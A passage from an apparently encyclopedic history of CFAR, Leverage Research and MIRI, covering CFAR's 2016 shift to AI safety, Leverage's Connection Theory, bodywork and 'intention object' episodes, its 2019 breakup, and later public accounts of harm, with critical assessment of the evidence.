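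CFAR planned to spend $720,000 of the $1,035,000 July grant on organisational improvements, including higher salaries, an executive assistant and outside accountants. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management was below its usual standard and had improved little in two years. It asked CFAR to publish figures on its impact, especially on alumni who had made important changes to their plans. In January 2017 CFAR released case studies of its influence on MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. A year later Open Philanthropy gave it another $1 million for general support.

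### The decision to put AI risk first

By the end of 2016, CFAR had already spent two summers recruiting for MIRI. Salamon (2016) made this priority official that December in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, announcing that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety" and that it would try to improve thinking among the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. It would focus on AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people with a serious interest in how thinking works.

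Salamon argued that AI safety had plenty of supporters but too few people who could reason well about it. She thought spreading CFAR's current opinions would not help, because making AI safe was an unsolved research problem. CFAR would instead teach general thinking skills. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of predictions by squaring their errors. If an event happens, a forecast that gave it a 90 percent chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that lower scores are better, so boosting them would mean making people worse at predicting.

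Other readers had more serious objections. Some commenters on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* also thought AI safety was important, but one feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept that view instead of thinking it through. This reader suggested starting a second organisation for AI and leaving CFAR as it was. Another, who doubted MIRI's work, had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to go partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI.

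The fullest criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that worry. They would also have no clear way to tell whether they were succeeding, because AI risk has no measure like the global temperature, which shows how the fight against climate change is going. The lawyer had hoped that rationality training would produce mayors, professors and Olympic athletes, and was disappointed to see mostly happier engineers and a couple of research institutes. The lawyer expected to stop donating, and another donor said the same.

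A supporter of the change answered that people can plan together more easily when they know everyone shares the same goal. Someone else thought the lawyer was dismissing real achievements, including the Future of Life Institute, new companies and the growth of effective altruism.

Salamon (2016) gave CFAR's own defence on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, promising that instructors would give students all the information they would want, even if it might lead them away from CFAR's conclusions. Instructors would also introduce students to good thinkers with other views and avoid any method that would work less well if the students understood it. This last rule is a sensible safeguard against deliberate manipulation, but it helps less with the lawyer's main worry, because instructors who all agree may choose one-sided methods without realising it.

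Salamon also admitted that she had "goofed this up" in her dealings with Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation that favoured no particular cause. She blamed poor planning rather than deceit. Her admission suggests that, for some time before the announcement, CFAR had been less neutral than two of its founders expected. In explaining its July grant, Open Philanthropy likewise described CFAR as particularly interested in finding people to work on AI risk.

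CFAR found its new position hard to explain. Readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) complained about its jargon, and one asked for evidence that the people CFAR trained were "in an unusually good position to help the world". *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) opened another discussion of the change. Salamon replied that CFAR should stand for "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she had not yet worked out how to say this clearly.

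CFAR kept running its general workshops, which Salamon said gave it new ideas and part of its income. Timelines Wiki lists eight main workshops in 2017, twice as many as in 2015. So the readers who feared that CFAR would abandon the public were wrong about the next few years, though the number of workshops can't show whether the teaching became less open-minded.

### The complaints about Brent Dill

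CFAR encouraged its alumni to keep in touch through parties, reunions and online groups. A volunteer body, the Alumni Community Disputes Council, dealt with conflicts among them. Brent Dill, a member of the community, was accused of sexual harassment and other manipulative behaviour, and in 2018 the council's handling of the allegations became a public controversy.

On 21 September CFAR disbanded the council because of its poor decisions in the case. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, executive director since that February, wrote that if the council had lacked resources and oversight, "that is our fault and not the fault of the volunteer council members". He apologised to the people involved, to CFAR's alumni and to others in the community who had "needed better leadership". He said CFAR had only just begun to find out what had gone wrong, and he published a longer review of the case in March 2019.

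In its September statement, CFAR accepted responsibility for how it had set up and supervised the council, but did not explain which of the council's decisions were wrong. In *Brent Dill*, defenderofthebasic mentions a LessWrong article that compared CFAR's original report to a press release in Dill's favour. This suggests that the first response had leaned towards Dill, although the description is second-hand. The page is a defence of Dill by a supporter, who calls the picture of him as a monster "a made up story".

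Duncan Sabien, who had helped shape CFAR's programme for several years, moved to part-time work that autumn and had left by April 2019. Sabien's response to the affair had also drawn criticism, but CFAR's leaders said the departure had nothing to do with it.

The controversy also cost CFAR money. It had raised $759,829 in its 2017 fundraiser, but after the complaints it decided not to hold one in 2018. By April 2019 it was short of funds, and a $150,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, helped it avoid major cuts. CFAR asked the public for money again in December 2019, a month after four people protested at its alumni reunion. It raised $225,552, which exceeded its much lower target of $200,000 but was less than a third of its 2017 total.

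## 2011–2019: Leverage Research's psychology programme and how the organisation broke up

CFAR surveyed people before and after its workshops, whereas Leverage Research relied mostly on individual cases, many of them from its own staff, and on a theory of the mind that Geoff Anders developed in 2008, three years before he founded the organisation. Much of the evidence about what happened at Leverage comes from a July 2026 report by Laurenson, which SFF partly funded. She is a close friend of one of her main sources, the physicist James Dama, and she relates Leverage's stranger findings to her own spiritual experiences, so her interpretations deserve more caution than the statements she quotes.

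### Connection Theory and charting

In *A Critique of Leverage Research's Connection Theory* (2012), Peter Hurford, then a psychology student, summarised the theory's main claims:

1. Each person has a few "intrinsic goods", things they want for their own sake, such as social acceptance or world peace.
2. People always believe that they will eventually get these things.
3. They change their other beliefs rationally in response to evidence, unless this would mean giving up hope of an intrinsic good.
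4. They do whatever they believe will best secure their intrinsic goods.

On this view, people keep a bad habit because they see it, perhaps without realising, as a step towards something they want. They will drop it if they find another way to get the same thing. Anders gave the example of his own habit of reading news websites, which had taken up one to three hours a day for at least two years. After charting himself, he predicted that he would stop if he had another way to learn about the world that did not interfere with his other goals, such as good relations with his family. He made the change in January 2009 and reported that the habit ended.

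To make a chart, a facilitator asks someone about their beliefs, goals and actions, and draws the answers as boxes joined by arrows. From 2014, Leverage often combined charting with belief reporting, in which a person uses introspection to test whether they believe a statement or its opposite.

Nevin Freeman used charting on his social anxiety, which made him very uncomfortable even when walking past people in the street. He and a colleague traced the feeling to his beliefs about how society labels some people as creepy. A simple chart might run from "stay on guard near strangers" to "nobody thinks I am creepy" to "people accept me". The two men decided that some of his beliefs were irrational and talked through them until the beliefs seemed to change. Freeman felt waves of tingling and relaxation, and afterwards he was noticeably less anxious in public.

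Many people would find a conversation like this helpful, and Laurenson points out that self-help teachers have long worked on "limiting beliefs" in a similar way. Freeman's relief is therefore some evidence that talking through a fear with a patient colleague helps, but very little evidence for Connection Theory in particular.

### The published evidence and its critics

Anders's main evidence came from two charts, one of himself and one of a friend. He used them to make 60 predictions of the form "if this person does X, they will change in way Y", and tested 22. By his count, 16 came true, five were too hard to judge and one failed because of a mistake in the chart. Hurford asked why Anders had left the other 38 untested, and objected that both subjects might have wanted the theory to succeed.

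Of the theory's 17 predictions with a clear result, 16 were therefore correct. Anyone who accepted the excuse for the failure would count a perfect record. This may be the "100% success rate" that the pseudonymous post *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence* (2014) compared to results a schoolchild would forge. The post also made personal accusations against Anders without supporting evidence, and some readers called it a political attack.

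In another test, Anders charted seven people and found he could explain all their beliefs as either rational or necessary for keeping hope in an intrinsic good. This is weak evidence, because an imaginative interviewer could fit almost any belief into one of those categories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky remembered asking Anders at a meetup what the theory predicted he would see that existing cognitive science did not, though he warned that his memory might be wrong. Anders replied online that he could not yet derive general predictions, such as how often people do some observable thing, and could only make predictions about a particular person from their chart. A commenter answered that a detailed model of one person will usually beat a general model of humanity, whichever theory it is based on. The same commenter said that even old books on hypnotism teach readers to look for what someone gains from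 a bad habit, so a good therapist might well have predicted the change in Anders's news reading. Anders accepted that willpower could explain the change.

Another reader asked whether anything could prove the theory false, since Anders could always say that he had misidentified the goals of anyone who acted against them. Anders replied in the comments on *Introducing Leverage Research* (2012) that the chart fixes the goals in advance. One sample chart implied that a man would stop playing video games idly once he believed that he could reliably be "cool", so the theory would be wrong if he came to believe this and kept playing idly. Anders added that having to revise people's goals repeatedly would be a serious warning sign. This is a reasonable answer, but the test depended on the man's own reports of what he believed and did.

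Hurford also thought the theory conflicted with the research on cognitive biases. Jasen Murray, then Leverage's main researcher on the subject, tried to explain scope insensitivity, people's tendency to ignore how many animals a donation would save. He suggested that people donate mostly for social approval, and that saving a hundred times as many birds does not earn a hundred times the approval. This explanation is plausible, but Murray already knew the result when he proposed it.

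Murray agreed that the existing documents were not persuasive. He planned to train many researchers until they could independently draw the same chart from the same information, and then to begin large-scale testing. That would have been a much better test, but seven years later Hesketh-Rowe still described testing as the next step. Leverage hoped to do it by teaching some of its tools to academics.

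Anders thought Connection Theory was false but useful. He did not think academic psychology was a real science yet, and he wanted to found a science of psychology as early physicists had founded physics. Hesketh-Rowe said Leverage had treated the theory as a "paradigm", a framework for research, and agreed with critics that there was too little evidence to believe it. A framework can be worth exploring before anyone has proved it, but outsiders can judge it only by what it helps people discover. Leverage made the theory harder to judge by taking its documents about it off the web, which Hesketh-Rowe called a mistake.

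### The levitating pill

Tyler Alterman had worked in psychology laboratories before he came to Leverage, and he had lost confidence in the field because so many published findings failed to replicate. He discussed this "crisis of faith" on a walk with Anders, who asked him to imagine taking a pill, floating off the ground for five minutes, and then doing it again with a second pill from the same jar. Anders asked whether he would really need a controlled trial to believe that the pills worked.

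Alterman and some of his colleagues concluded that they should look for effects large enough to discover without big samples or control groups. Mainstream scientists might have overlooked such effects.

The argument works for levitation because people never float spontaneously, hoping to float has no effect, and any bystander can see whether it happened. Anxiety and pain are different, because expecting a treatment to help often makes people feel better, and a long session with a sympathetic colleague gives them good reason to expect help. Freeman's sudden calm could have come from this placebo effect.

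A harder case is a researcher who had had incapacitating headaches since she was seven. In 2016 colleagues helped her chart her beliefs about them, and she decided that the cause was a belief connecting a nerve in her head with attention. In 2024 she told Laurenson that the headaches were much better and that she no longer lost whole days to them. A short-lived placebo effect can't easily explain eight years of improvement, but a recurring illness can also ease for unrelated reasons. To tell whether charting helped, someone would have to compare her with similar patients who had not used it.

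Selection could also make charting look effective when it isn't. Suppose 45 people each try charting on ten problems, and 5 percent of those problems were about to clear up anyway. The group will see about 22 cures even if charting does nothing. Members will tell each other about these and forget most of the other 428 attempts. One LessWrong commenter remarked of self-help techniques that an author whose method works on five people out of 500 can still fill the back cover with testimonials.

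Leverage did not always publicise its disappointments. In July 2013 several members began experimenting with polyphasic sleep, which means sleeping in several short periods a day instead of one long one. A year later LessWrong users complained that the group had ignored requests for the results. Leverage has since listed sleep among the subjects it gave up because the work was too difficult for the likely benefit.

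In 2017 some members used charting to improve their reflexes in the computer game *Super Hexagon*, and their scores rose. Scores are better evidence than self-reported feelings, but people also improve at a game by playing it. Leverage could have separated the two effects by having half the players practise without charting.

By 2018 some of Leverage's researchers believed they could hold up a hand and "read" information from a person standing several feet away. Freeman suggested putting the person behind a wall and asking the reader whether anyone was there. Someone who only guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, so the test needed no large sample. An effect as obvious as levitation should have shown up in minutes. Freeman's colleagues brought him examples they found convincing, but he could always think of an ordinary way for the reader to have got the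 information. He still believes they had found something real and would eventually have made sense of it.

### The building on Lake Merritt

Leverage outgrew its Oakland house about a year after the 2013 EA Summit and moved to a four-storey apartment building beside Lake Merritt. It also rented offices across the street, including a former psychotherapy practice with soundproof double doors. Leverage Research says it turned down an offer of a $10 million venture fund in 2014 to concentrate on training. In the "basic facts" thread on the EA Forum, Hesketh-Rowe passed on a rough estimate that by 2019 Leverage and Paradigm Academy had given light training to about 400 people and worked in depth with about 60.

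Staff chose their own research and could start new teams when they liked. So many people started teams that in 2014 Anders put everyone's photograph on a wall of the main conference room, grouped by team, and moved the pictures as people changed jobs. Emily Crotteau remembers the early years as "very, very idyllic". Members staged plays, sang sea shanties and went out for late-night meals together. They also worried about becoming a cult, and watched a video called *How to Start a Cult* several times to learn the warning signs.

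From April 2012 Leverage restricted what its members could tell outsiders, because it feared that somebody might misuse its research, particularly if a method of self-improvement turned out to be very powerful. In 2015 Anders also worried about new employees learning private information such as the names of donors. He told existing members to keep certain secrets from the first class of trainees, who lived in the same building, and told the trainees to find them out. The trainees did not learn the secrets until after the course.

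Alterman recalls that the operations staff prepared for a future in which intelligence services might try to hack Leverage. He took these precautions as a sign that his colleagues were serious about their work. But the precautions were not evidence that Leverage had discovered anything valuable, and the same secrecy kept outsiders from checking.

### Political differences

Leverage deliberately hired people with a wide range of opinions. Samo Burja, a Slovenian who joined in 2015 to study why societies remain stable, was already involved in neoreaction, an online right-wing subculture with links to the technology world. Leverage later hired more neoreactionaries. Some of them mocked a group of colleagues as a "witch cult" or complained that feminists at work persecuted them for their politics. Others disapproved of the open relationships common at Leverage. In 2018 a neoreactionary group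 with several members at Leverage began requiring members in good standing to be monogamous, although Burja and at least one other neoreactionary were in open relationships.

The staff's politics caused a public dispute in 2019, after the news site Splinter published emails that Jonah Bennett, a former Leverage employee, had sent to a white nationalist mailing list. According to an EA Forum user, the emails included jokes about a Holocaust survivor. Bennett, who had co-founded *Palladium* magazine with another neoreactionary from Leverage, said he had befriended white nationalists to gather information about them. The forum user found this only partly plausible and at first inferred that Leverage had employed "a whole lot of really racist employees". The user later withdrew the claim, apologised and said that about five such employees was plausible.

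Another user had met around 15 of the 60 or more people who had worked for Leverage and thought that most had no interest in neoreaction. Hesketh-Rowe defended the mixture of views as good for research. She had found the discussions sometimes uncomfortable but always respectful. Methods varied less, since nearly everyone at Leverage, whatever their politics, used and helped to develop the same introspection techniques.

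### Ten masters in three years

Leverage created Paradigm Academy to turn these techniques into a business. Anders and his colleagues looked for a "training formula" that could reliably produce outstanding people. Freeman says they wondered why Elon Musk could run several ambitious companies at once when most founders struggled with ordinary ones. They attributed the difference to personality, and hoped to teach people mastery without the abrasiveness that often came with it.

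Anders's 2017 promise to Peter Thiel allowed Leverage to either train the ten "masters" or find them. This made it a poor test of the training, because Leverage could meet it by recruiting ten people who were already exceptional. Four men came to hold the title inside Leverage: Anders, Burja, a bodywork teacher and a man developing his own school of meditation. At least three of them cannot have become masters through Leverage's training, since Anders and Burja had begun their main work before they joined and the bodywork teacher had brought his methods with him.

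A former member told Laurenson that the title gave its holders a "halo" that hid faults in their character and ethics. One woman filed a complaint accusing Burja of sexual abuse and misconduct. Anders says an internal investigation found that Burja had "acted with bad judgment". Burja denies any wrongdoing and says the complaint came from a former girlfriend, not a colleague, after a messy personal conflict.

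### The turn to bodywork

Leverage's interest in touch and "energy" began when its members visited the energy healer in 2015. Alterman expected nonsense. The healer waved her hands around him, snapped her fingers and made small breathing sounds, and he began to shake. He ended up on the floor in what felt like a trance. When he came round, colleagues he knew as unemotional were weeping and trembling around him. Observers told him his body had responded even to gestures behind his back. Freeman later objected to this kind of evidence, because Alterman may have heard the healer.

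From about 2016, Leverage's researchers reported parts of their minds that they could not focus on. Some called the boundary "the partition", after the divisions of a computer's hard drive. Bodywork seemed to offer a way past it. The bodywork teacher who arrived in 2017 said he had learned from old masters in the East. Dama had a session with him during his recruitment. The teacher touched him very lightly, and Dama felt as if he had woken from a month's sleep. Dama had been drinking two or three cups of coffee a day, but afterwards a little caffeine made him jittery.

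One employee had a worse experience, reporting days of severe nausea after the teacher pressed on their chest. A former member remembers him claiming that he could cause or cure cancer by touch. He and Anders each boasted to colleagues about psychologically manipulating the other, or blamed the other for problems. The teacher left soon after an argument in late 2017. His girlfriend, a researcher who had previously dated Burja, also left. She had set off a security alarm by using an automated tool to collect files for her work, which made it look as if she was hacking Leverage. The teacher did not respond to Laurenson, but an acquaintance told her that his time at Leverage had "traumatized" him.

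Bodywork continued without him. Crotteau developed a popular method in which she touched a person and described any ideas or images that came to her, while a colleague charted the person. In one session Anders pictured a warehouse full of conveyor belts, and Crotteau and another colleague exclaimed that they had found the same warehouse. The coincidence impressed them, but it would have been much stronger evidence if each had written down a description before hearing the others.

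Leverage's handbook warned recruits to expect "serious emotional challenges", and recruiters listed twitching, shaking, severe depression, paranoia, nightmares and sexual arousal as apparent side effects of its techniques. But these warnings were no substitute for supervision, and few of the staff had any professional training in psychology.

### The meeting of 4 July 2018

By mid-2018 staff often described a colleague who could not work after a session as "taken out", and used "emergency" for someone who was screaming or convulsing and might need days of help. Crotteau called a meeting on 4 July to discuss safety. Her notes listed these effects:

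| Who was affected | Effects that Crotteau had seen |
|---|---|
| People receiving bodywork | Bad headaches, fever, nausea, fear, "overwhelm", being unable to bear company |
| People giving bodywork | Bad headaches, exhaustion, nausea, "metaphysical unease" |

Her colleagues also reported panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears, rashes, runny noses, a dislike of touch and persistent unpleasant mental images. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell how many of these problems bodywork had caused. But pausing a risky procedure requires much less evidence than claiming that it works, and Crotteau recommended slowing down.

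Anders rebuked her soon afterwards. She recalls him saying that she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed that Crotteau and her friends, including Dama, were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. Both accounts may be accurate, and he does not dispute the symptoms in either. Crotteau thought about leaving but stayed because she expected things to get much worse and did not want to abandon her colleagues.

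Leverage also kept hiring, although Crotteau, who had once led its recruitment, suggested that it stop. On 16 August new employees sat in a meeting where Crotteau cried while colleagues discussed whether they were dealing with "magic". Dama was getting worse too. He had panic attacks, became afraid to drive and began to recover what seemed to be memories of childhood sexual abuse. He knew that such memories are unreliable, which confused him further.

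### Fear of contagion

Members began calling things they perceived in their minds "intention objects" if these seemed to have a will of their own. Some called them demons, while others rejected that word or doubted that the objects existed. In late 2018 several groups decided that the objects could spread from person to person, and many members became acutely paranoid during a few months that they later called "the Intention War".

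Tee Barnett, who joined that year, was told by his working group that he was unknowingly passing objects to them like germs. His colleagues said they could sense this even when he felt nothing, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. Barnett refused and left the group. He had found its short cleansing meditations surprisingly helpful, but would not let others control him based on a claim he could not check. Zoe Curzi, who was in the same group, later wrote an essay about her months of fear.

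Barnett compares the conflict to a dispute between someone who believes in germs and wants to keep a distance, and a sceptic who cannot see why. The sceptic could look at germs through a microscope, but the accused person at Leverage had no equivalent way to settle the question. Earlier, three women had separately told Crotteau about similar nightmares in which a figure resembling one colleague sexually harmed them. Crotteau and others wondered whether this colleague was causing the dreams unconsciously, and spoke to the person without reaching a satisfying answer. Nobody can disprove an accusation of unconscious influence by denying it, because the accusation assumes that they are unaware of what they are doing.

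Dama, who had experience modelling diseases, treated the problem as an epidemic. He brought representatives of the main groups together to share information, and they concluded that each contagion worked on particular emotional weaknesses. Members could supposedly become immune by dealing with those weaknesses in advance. Suggestion would also explain this pattern, since frightened people who live together and constantly examine their own minds are likely to start noticing whatever their friends report. The remedy may also have prolonged the fear, because it gave people a reason to keep looking for weaknesses in themselves.

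### Colleagues, partners, landlords and therapists

A therapist does not normally employ a patient, live with them or date them. These limits let the patient speak freely, refuse a treatment or leave without losing a job, a home or a partner. Leverage had few such limits. In mid-2018, for example, one of Dama's two girlfriends was his superior in the psychology department. When she began screaming and convulsing in the building, a colleague fetched Dama to help her, in effect as her therapist. His own nightmares and episodes of catatonia returned that day.

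Anders himself had the same conflicts of interest. In April 2018 an employee who was in a relationship with him discovered that he was also secretly involved with another colleague, with whom he practised bodywork. Anders told Laurenson that this was "the worst thing I've done". He also said that he had reasoned much less well during this period, perhaps because of the psychological experiments. If he is right, the experiments impaired the person who decided whether they were safe, and Leverage had nobody above him to step in.

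Members who disagreed with a decision also had few independent people to turn to. Their manager might be a former partner or the person who knew their most private fears, and many members depended on Leverage for their home or visa. Leverage's leaders could also treat an ordinary dispute as a problem in someone's mind. Leverage Research now lists relying too much on psychological solutions among its mistakes, along with disdain for conventional wisdom. That wisdom includes the ordinary rules that separate work, treatment and private life.

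### The end of Leverage 1.0

By early 2019 the worst of the Intention War was over, but the groups still distrusted each other, and some were looking for their own funding. Several researchers had stopped sharing their results with Anders or with other teams. The currency project that Freeman hoped would support everyone was not yet making money.

Anders says he decided to end the project after talking to one of the leaders of the psychology programme, who seemed "worn down" and "miserable". On 30 June 2019 he called everyone to the conference room, told them that the organisation no longer served its purpose, and began taking their photographs off the wall. He cried so hard that he forgot other people were there, and when he looked up they were all still standing and watching him.

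Staff received a month's notice and, in some cases, a little money to help them start again. Crotteau thought Anders was announcing a reorganisation, and says many colleagues did not believe the break-up was permanent until they had to return their keys. Some groups kept working in the building until the lease ended in early 2020.

Later in 2019, Hesketh-Rowe told effective altruists that Leverage had restructured because its teams had grown too independent for it to coordinate, and many staff did not want stronger central management. Leverage Research (2023) agrees that coordination failed, but also admits that Anders had little skill or experience as a manager, and adds that research on intention objects divided the staff and seemed to be harming some of them. Hesketh-Rowe had not mentioned that research or the harm in her 2019 explanation.

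## 2018–2026: Accounts of harm and the replies to them

In 2019 few people outside Leverage knew how badly its last year had gone. The anonymous "basic facts" post of August 2018 dealt mainly with Leverage's spending, output and secrecy. Gossip about "séances" and "demons" had reached the wider community by 2018, according to Laurenson, but it died down during the pandemic. In late 2021 several people published long accounts of what they had seen, and the argument spread from Leverage to MIRI and CFAR.

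### The anonymous list of September 2021

BayAreaHuman, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, wrote *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* because Anders was looking for money to study scientific progress, and people deciding whether to support him might not know how he had run his earlier project. BayAreaHuman had befriended a few members of Leverage between 2016 and 2018 and did not feel harmed by the group. Another LessWrong user vouched for BayAreaHuman as a community member in good standing.

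Several claims concerned control. Members signed an agreement that stopped them from publishing almost anything, and one got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. Paid staff had charting sessions with a "trainer" who also judged their work. Members believed that no other organisation had a plan that could save the world. They hoped to gain enough power to take over American or global government so that they could help humanity coordinate better.

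The author had heard both good and bad reports of charting. Some outsiders said that sessions with a Paradigm Academy coach had helped them greatly. Some members who did a lot of charting inside Leverage said it had left their minds feeling detached or fragmented, which they found hard to reverse. Both reports could be true if the harm depended on how much charting people did, or on whether the person charting them was also their boss.

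The author compared Leverage to a published checklist for "high-demand groups", a term they considered more exact than "cult", but did not judge whether the project had done more good than harm. After publication, they rewrote a passage about Anders dating employees. It now mentions three women in ten years and gives no reason to think any relationship was non-consensual. The author almost regretted raising the subject, because readers were making too much of it. Such corrections make the rest of the list more credible, though much of it still relied on what friends had told the author.

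Leverage replied within days. In *Updates from Leverage Research*, Hesketh-Rowe wrote on its behalf that it no longer took part in the rationality community and that people there lacked context about its history. A former employee of Paradigm Academy did not dispute most of the list but thought its author had picked facts to put readers off while sounding objective. This person also found "high-demand" an odd description, because staff used to complain of having too much freedom. Someone else pointed out that schedules had become much fuller from about 2017. The former employee, who was busy with a cryptocurrency project by then, agreed and no longer claimed to speak for the later years. Much of the disagreement about daily life at Leverage may come from people remembering different periods.

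### Zoe Curzi's essay

Curzi, who had worked in Leverage's psychology programme, published an essay in October 2021 describing "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She said that for months she had prayed for hours on most nights to rid herself of "demons" she felt she had caught from colleagues. She recognised that this sounded insane, but said she had experienced real effects. She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress and many items on a list of the after-effects of leaving a cult.

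Much of the essay was about power, and Jessica Taylor (2021) quotes several passages from it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. According to Curzi, trainers did deep psychological work on people they also lived with, made funding decisions about or relied on for friendship, while staff hardly ever did such work on their superiors. A few months after Curzi joined, a supervisor she trusted told her privately that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, "better than Kant". The plan for saving the world, she wrote, required young recruits to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk. She also wrote that Leverage had been very good at convincing her that her feelings didn't matter, and that after leaving she needed years to trust her own judgement again.

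The person who wrote the 2018 "basic facts" post supported Curzi's account in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion of her essay. They had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014, and had just received an email saying that Anders suspected them of writing the post. They confirmed the plan to become like Musk and take over the world, and recalled people working about 80 hours a week. They had not heard any talk of demons, but that part of Curzi's story took place four years later. They rated Leverage about 9 on a scale of how far an organisation distorts its members' sense of reality, and rated no other group they knew, including MIRI and CFAR, above 7.

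In November 2018 Anders gave an internal talk about how "magic" was affecting the research, and a recording later appeared on Leverage's YouTube channel. One of his examples was a bodywork session in which the practitioner pictured something like a demon. So Curzi's memory is not the only evidence for the talk of demons, which outsiders found the hardest part to believe.

Former colleagues whom Laurenson interviewed supported Curzi, and some were grateful that she had spoken out, but many thought she had misdescribed other people. They admitted using the word "séance", for example, but some said she had given the wrong idea of the activity. A member of her working group respected her experience but said many of the details she gave were "diametrically opposed" to what this person felt had happened. These objections apply much more to her claims about colleagues than to her account of her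 own fear, on which she is the best witness.

Curzi wrote that departing staff had signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. Leverage later shared the text of an information agreement from the time of the break-up, and said it had intended the agreement to be socially rather than legally binding. In a small community, social pressure can be enough to keep people quiet. One woman outside Leverage wrote that she had broken a promise of secrecy to a friend by asking someone else whether what the friend had told her was normal. When she admitted this to the friend, she lost the friendship for good.

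### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and worked on logical induction. A few days after Curzi's essay appeared, she read a commenter's claim that the established rationalist communities had excellent norms against what had happened at Leverage. She thought this was "definitely false" and that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

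In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

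She connected her delusions to her work. As MIRI moved towards private research, it told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, people discouraged her because a real discussion of the subject might make it arrive sooner. After more than a year of taking seriously the idea that a blog post could help to end the world, she found it easy to believe that her thoughts could do the same.

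She also saw parallels in how the groups treated self-improvement. When she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, the instructor said yes. According to Taylor, Anna Salamon did much of the "debugging" (conversations that look for the cause of a personal problem), and more senior people could debug others without being debugged in return. Taylor still valued many of the techniques and did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

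Soares, who had been Taylor's executive director, replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. She had written that he often spoke of needing a plan for making the whole future go well. In her example, a narrow AI would design nanotechnology for copying a human mind into a computer, which would let a small group take over the world. Soares answered that this was his best concrete idea at the time, though he did not have much confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor added his clarification to her post. It removes any suggestion that MIRI intended to rule the world, but confirms that its director discussed plans on that scale with his staff. Soares did not address the secrecy rules, which fit the policy MIRI announced in 2018.

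People from CFAR gave conflicting answers. Salamon said that some people had planned to become like Musk, but that CFAR usually accepted people who did not want to change themselves. A pseudonymous commenter wrote that CFAR's staff drifted away from their families and came to look down on outsiders as "normies". Another person who knew CFAR well replied that this matched "zero percent" of their experience. A long-time participant estimated that Salamon had led them in a deep or instructional conversation only about once every four months, but admitted that they had been too willing to defer to her early on.

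CFAR held an event that year at which current and former staff tried to talk openly about things the organisation had kept hidden. Salamon found it healing. A former curriculum director had declined the invitation because they could not believe they would be welcome or safe there. Those who came had good reason to praise the event, but CFAR could not hear from people who felt unable to attend.

In the discussion of Curzi's essay, one user repeated an allegation that CFAR's leaders had tolerated serious misconduct by Brent Dill and by another man. Salamon replied that she should have seen the problem with Dill much sooner, and should have asked the other man more questions when he told her he had been "bad at consent". She disputed parts of an accuser's account of a meeting with her, and denied ever regarding abuse as acceptable.

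Some readers were angry with Taylor for shifting attention from Leverage. A friend of Curzi's, who had lived with her while she prepared her essay, thought the comparison belittled what Curzi had been through. Taylor's post soon had three times as many comments as Curzi's, and at least two people who had thought of writing about Leverage said they had been distracted from doing so. Another commenter, who had worked for MIRI and CFAR and knew people at Leverage, was very confident that Leverage had harmed more people and in a different way.

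In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan came to a similar view after interviewing ten people connected with various troubled groups. CFAR had sometimes failed to keep course development, staff management and therapy separate, but it tested its techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each. Some of Leverage's research groups held sessions of up to ten hours on each other. Brennan is a member of the community and discloses that the interviewees included former partners. But the contrast is concrete, and it would explain why the same interest in fixing one's own mind did more damage at Leverage.

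### Michael Vassar's circle

In a comment on Taylor's post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offered a different explanation for the breakdowns she described. He wrote that she had left out her connection to Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. According to Alexander, Vassar and his friends believed that ordinary society was corrupt and traumatising, and tried to free people from it through intense conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelic drugs. He alleged that this made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and caused several cases of psychosis, and that members of the group then discouraged the victims from seeking treatment.

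Alexander thought most or all of the people in Taylor's cluster of cases had ties to Vassar's circle or to a related group. He rejected her suggestion that Leverage had handled such experiences better by discussing them openly, and said people around MIRI had been right to worry about her. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for every point and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased.

A friend of Vassar's, who had also had a psychotic break in 2017, replied that Vassar had played no part in causing it. The friend had always refused the cannabis and psilocybin that Vassar occasionally recommended. The friend suspected that Vassar sought out unusual people who were already more likely to become ill, so a link between knowing him and having a breakdown would not show that he caused it. Someone else found it ironic that readers were calling for Vassar to be isolated because of his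 effect on people's minds, while congratulating themselves on being saner than Leverage, where people had isolated colleagues for supposedly spreading mental objects.

In December 2021 Taylor answered Alexander in *Occupational Infohazards*. She agreed that she and Vassar thought professionals often suffered trauma and worked in corrupt organisations, but said Alexander had exaggerated their views. She argued that either MIRI and CFAR were no worse than other professional workplaces, in which case she and Vassar were right about such workplaces, or they were worse, in which case her complaint about them was justified.

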